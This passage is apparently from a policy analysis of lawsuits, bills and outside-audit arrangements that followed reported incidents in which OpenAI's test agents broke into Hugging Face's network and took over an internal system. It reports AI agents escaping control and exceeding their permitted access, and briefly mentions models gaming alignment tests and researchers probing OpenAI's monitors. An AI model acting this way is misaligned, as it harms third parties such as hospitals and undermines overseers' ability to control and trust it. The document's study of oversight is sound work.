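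According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and claims the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

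The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under this law, the state can rely on misleading statements without proving that a particular victim lost money. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance whose potential harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe* testing. OpenAI could reply that a court should weigh the value of the whole testing programme, including what defenders learn from it. But if OpenAI could have run the same tests safely, the state's comparison is better.

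California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, including monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 violations by two defendants, the penalties would be only $400,000. In 2022, however, a California appeals court upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, after the trial judge had counted individual misleading communications about a medical implant.

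None of these remedies would compensate Hugging Face for its clean-up. They would mostly serve to make OpenAI take precautions. The complaint justifies this by arguing that the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He also listed steps the company has taken since July, such as strengthening safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His first point is a fair objection to California's choice of defendant but a weak defence for OpenAI, since a whole industry can be careless. The later improvements matter more to whether the court still needs to order changes than to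 whether OpenAI was careful in July. Nothing in the case has been proved, and no court has ruled on either claim.

### Other actions against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. After a federal judge returned the case to state court, Florida asked on 28 September for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. The motion relies on the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins and on OpenAI's own warnings. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*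 (2026). Florida's request would cover even a harmless model. The consumer law it cites provides for injunctions that apply "throughout the state", so it is doubtful that a Florida judge could control training elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the motion in October and reported no ruling.

On 30 September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI faced another suit over attacks by its agents, and that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. The same day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after joining 14 other states in demanding answers about the Hugging Face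 attack.

### Proposals in Congress

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, argued that AI companies should follow the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". His bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is less strict. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block offenders.

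In the test case, the bill would deal with the problem of intent, because a laboratory that runs a hacking test can hardly claim it had no reason to suspect its model could hack. But a court would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, and Weil wants to avoid that question. Criminal penalties would also frighten open-weight developers, because users can remove their safeguards.

Hawley's earlier bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that it would set back American AI and the economy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also includes a title on "unconscionable" limits on liability. This matters to deployers because, according to Dickinson Wright, a large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for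 its AI's mistakes. Such terms can shift the cost from the developer to its customer, but they can't take away the rights of a third party, such as a hospital, that never agreed to them.

A House Democrat proposed draft legislation on 7 October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day. The September hearing ended without agreement, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026), and the White House prefers voluntary commitments. Hawley and Murphy's bill was still a proposal in November.

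### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further by revising its Product Liability Directive, which now expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Victims sue under national law, so a member state that adopts the rules late or incompletely could delay their claims. National laws can also differ on some points, such as whether a company is liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time.

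The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove negligence. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. These rules address much of Weil's complaint about evidence without making developers pay for every accident.

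The directive would do little for the hospital in either case, because only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, though other laws may. A patient injured when the hospital's systems failed might have a claim under the directive, but a patient whose records the thief merely copied wouldn't.

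That patient would still have to show that the model was defective because it helped the thief. If the court agreed, the thief's part in the harm wouldn't reduce what the developer owed. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a volunteer's model should be safe from claims, but an open-weight model that a company supplies as part of its business may not be. The test case mostly falls outside the directive, because a company isn't liable under it for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service.

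## Having outsiders check the developer's precautions

A lawsuit comes after the harm, and the company being sued usually holds the evidence. Before any harm occurs, the developer sets its own thresholds, tests whether a model has crossed them, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. If it makes a mistake or judges itself too leniently, nobody else may find out until an agent has gained unauthorized access to, for example, a hospital's servers.

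### What an outside check needs

Outside inspectors need access to an AI developer's precautions and enough expertise to recognize inadequate ones. The developer shouldn't choose the inspectors, and they should be free to publish what they find. Failing an inspection should also have consequences, just as a restaurant can be closed if its grade is bad enough.

Competence may be the hardest thing for outside auditors to supply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is a solid standard to audit against. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned in training to game the test. An auditor can confirm that a test network has no open connection, but can't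 yet certify that a model is trustworthy. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that other researchers can argue about it.

There can also be too much evidence for people to read. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins this autumn. Six people each reading one a minute, eight hours a day, would get through 720,000 in 250 days, or about 0.15% of them. Outside investigators therefore have to rely on AI for much of the reading. The three who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

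### Laws and promises now in place

None of the existing arrangements meets all five needs.

| Arrangement | What it mainly provides | What it mainly lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks under California's SB 53 | Publication, and fines for breaking a promise | Access, because outsiders see what the developer writes |
| Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | A regular check by someone else | Speed |
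| California's SB 813 and auditor registry | A way to identify competent auditors | Access, because a place on a list doesn't open a laboratory's doors |
| European Union enforcement, since August 2026 | Access and large fines | Reach over models still in testing |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | A public promise to use outside auditors | A penalty for breaking it |
| Assessors working inside the laboratory | Access | Independence, and any power to stop a test |

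California's SB 53 is deliberately mild and doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. The governor vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024 and asked a working group for advice, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill that followed, SB 53, as taking "a very light-touch approach". A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers internal use as well as release. Before it deploys a frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

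The developer may redact trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity or national security. The law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements may bring civil liability, but someone first has to notice that they are misleading. An employee is the most likely person to do so, and SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns.

The state learns more about incidents than the public does. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature and other agencies, but the yearly public summary, which starts in 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers won't be able to tell from the summary which one had the incidents.

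Illinois goes further by requiring audits, but a yearly audit can still come too late to do the most good. If one had taken place at OpenAI in December 2026, it could have found the June alert, but this would have been five months after the break-in at Hugging Face and more useful for the next test.

Mandatory audits also require auditors whom people can trust. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence in some lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. A registry of auditors helps if they have to prove their skill to be listed. Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. AVERI, an institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four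 levels of assurance to show this (MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)).

The European Commission's powers are much stronger. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with $40bn in revenue, 3% is $1.2bn, whereas California's maximum is $1m per violation. But the act exempts research and testing, so the Commission may have had no power over the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

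The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but nobody can fine them for breaking that promise. Outside testers can also lose access that a company gives voluntarily, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* shows, though American limits on foreign testers may explain that case.

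### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is the fullest assessment so far of California's SB 53. It treats the law as a way to collect evidence. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait, so the state lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose their reasoning, and has officials check it.

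On that view the law has had some success, because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Outside checking is less developed. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up its supply of evaluators, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Their concern about incidents seems justified, since a developer's lawyers could argue that SB 53 didn't require a report even on the Hugging Face incident.

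They also say the choice of which companies to cover will shape the system for years. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500m. Suppose a new laboratory raises $2bn, trains a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra and sells nothing. It would have to publish a report if it deployed the model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. A threshold that also counted research spending would include this laboratory. That makes sense because a model's danger to a hospital doesn't depend on its developer's sales.

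The level of detail in frameworks matters just as much, because the law's fines encourage developers to make vague promises, such as "We monitor tests appropriately", that are almost impossible to break. An outsider could check a promise that every hacking test will have a live monitor and a named person who can stop the test. California could require this detail without choosing the safeguards itself, by making each developer state what a safeguard should do, how it is tested, and what result would count as failure.

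### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outsiders can read a company's plans in its framework, but they need someone inside the company to see what it actually does. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and on the terms Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

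| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model, records of its actions, monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
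| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results, safety-case documents, approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information from them for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because the information looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. This right matters because it lets readers tell whether Apollo found nothing or was unable to look.

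The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells an assessor that a manager ignored an alert, for example, the assessor can search for the alert, but only in the models and dates the agreement covers. If the alert is outside those limits and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal but not the engineer's account.

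Assessors may not hear such stories often. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, says they have no access to Slack, where staff talk to one another. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him. He thinks Altman's pledge was an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to drop. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

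A larger gap, Zvi points out, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They study models, tests and monitors. Even if all four assessors reported good results, OpenAI could still let a test continue after an alert, as it did in June, or restart one too early, as it did in July.

Outside testing is still useful. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses (METR's *Updates*). A company that depends on those monitors to stop its agents would want to know about each weakness.

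Payment is a weak point in most kinds of auditing. METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no fee for these evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors had promised it about $71m in the six months to August. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Zvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5bn and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work. OpenAI's protocols do provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

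### How far Anthropic has gone

Anthropic has come closer to the original promise, at least with one evaluator. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public.

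Other evaluators have more limited roles. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Work with Accenture's AI business is at an early stage, and in October Anthropic was still talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a sensible standard for independence, which includes not owning shares in the company, but Anthropic decides which evaluators meet it.

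Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks have teams of resident examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He would judge the programme by whether the number of assessors grows as the models become more capable.

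Two METR studies from November give an idea of what such access can produce, although Anthropic arranged them before the embedded programme. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's own judgment about the threshold. Anthropic activated part of its safety policy in the same month as the review, though the timing doesn't prove that the review was the reason.

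The other study, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, shows the limits of the right to publish. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

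McCandlish has a good case for keeping training methods secret, but his case would be much weaker for evidence about an agent that broke into someone's network, because other laboratories need that evidence to prevent the next break-in. Even where secrecy is justified, a government office could read the full version, but in November no American law required Anthropic to share it with one.

### Anthropic's draft bill and California's proposals

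Anthropic has also proposed a law that would make outside evaluation compulsory. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that the company shared privately with members of Congress. The draft builds on a framework that would cover developers of very large models if they earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists.

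The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

None of the summer's incidents, from Hugging Face to the Medicare portal, did damage close to this scale. But the bill's standard is what could foreseeably happen, so it is fairer to consider what an evaluator would have said beforehand. If an evaluator inside OpenAI had seen the alert on 27 June and reported it within 72 hours, the government would have had the report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. Few evaluators would have called a network scan a billion-dollar risk, though, and the bill requires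 a report within 72 hours only for the dangers it lists.

By 7 July the argument was stronger, because agents had taken over an internal system and an escape that spread from company to company could cost billions. The NotPetya malware did about $10bn of damage in 2017. But OpenAI's lawyers could have answered that nothing suggested its agents would do anything similar, and a judge would probably have agreed.

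The threshold is also based on severity rather than expected harm. A test with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10bn of damage has an expected loss of $10m. A test almost certain to cause $100m of damage has an expected loss about ten times as large, yet the government couldn't block it under the bill.

One reason to make long halts difficult is that a blocked model can't help defenders, as Glasswing's members discovered in June when an export order cut off Mythos 5. Another is that officials could use a power that was easy to invoke to punish a company they disliked. These are much weaker objections to a three-day pause, or to an outside review before a laboratory restarts a test that has already harmed someone. A better bill would keep the court and the high threshold for blocking a model, but let the regulator order these smaller steps on weaker evidence.

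Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. California is still developing its own approach and issued recommendations on 18 November. If Congress passed the bill, California might be unable to act on its recommendations on those subjects, and the audits in Illinois could be at risk before they began.

A single national rule would spare developers several audits of the same precautions, but it would be harder to correct. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise its definitions, while Congress may take years to fix a law that everyone agrees is out of date. The group wants any federal law to let an agency change which developers the law covers and what they must report. Congress could also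 set a national minimum and leave stricter state laws in place, as the three rival bills for a federal regulator would.

### Cost, capture and leaks

Cost is a poor objection to outside assessment for the largest laboratories. If an assessor cost $500,000 a year, a team of six would cost $3m a year, less than OpenAI has been spending each week to review its agents' old runs. Small developers would feel the expense more, which is a reason to exempt them until their models become dangerous. People who understand these systems are scarcer than money, since the laboratories want to hire them too.

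That shortage makes capture more likely. An evaluator who depends on a laboratory for access, or hopes to work there, has a reason to go easy on it. The Carnegie report's contributors include one person who works at Transluce, one who has since joined Anthropic, one who has joined OpenAI, and one who now works at the Californian office that receives incident reports. They may all have been fair, and people without such connections might have written a less informed report.

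Stopping developers from choosing their own inspectors would help. In Gujarat, India, economists assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common pool, and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories polluted less. Governments could likewise assign AI auditors at random from a registry and pay them from a pool funded by all the large developers. A developer would need the right to reject an auditor who worked for a competitor, but not one whose last report was unfavourable.

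Secrets can also leak from outside assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive. Worry about such leaks is reasonable because a stolen list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards would be dangerous.

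Much of the risk comes from copying information out of the laboratory. Assessors who work on the company's computers in its offices, as METR's do at Anthropic, don't need to take information away. Technical methods can also keep the assessor's secrets from the company. MINT Research reports that Google DeepMind staff describe a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so the company can't train its model to pass. This works for a fixed set of questions, but it won't help an assessor who needs to read internal messages and ask an engineer why a test kept running.
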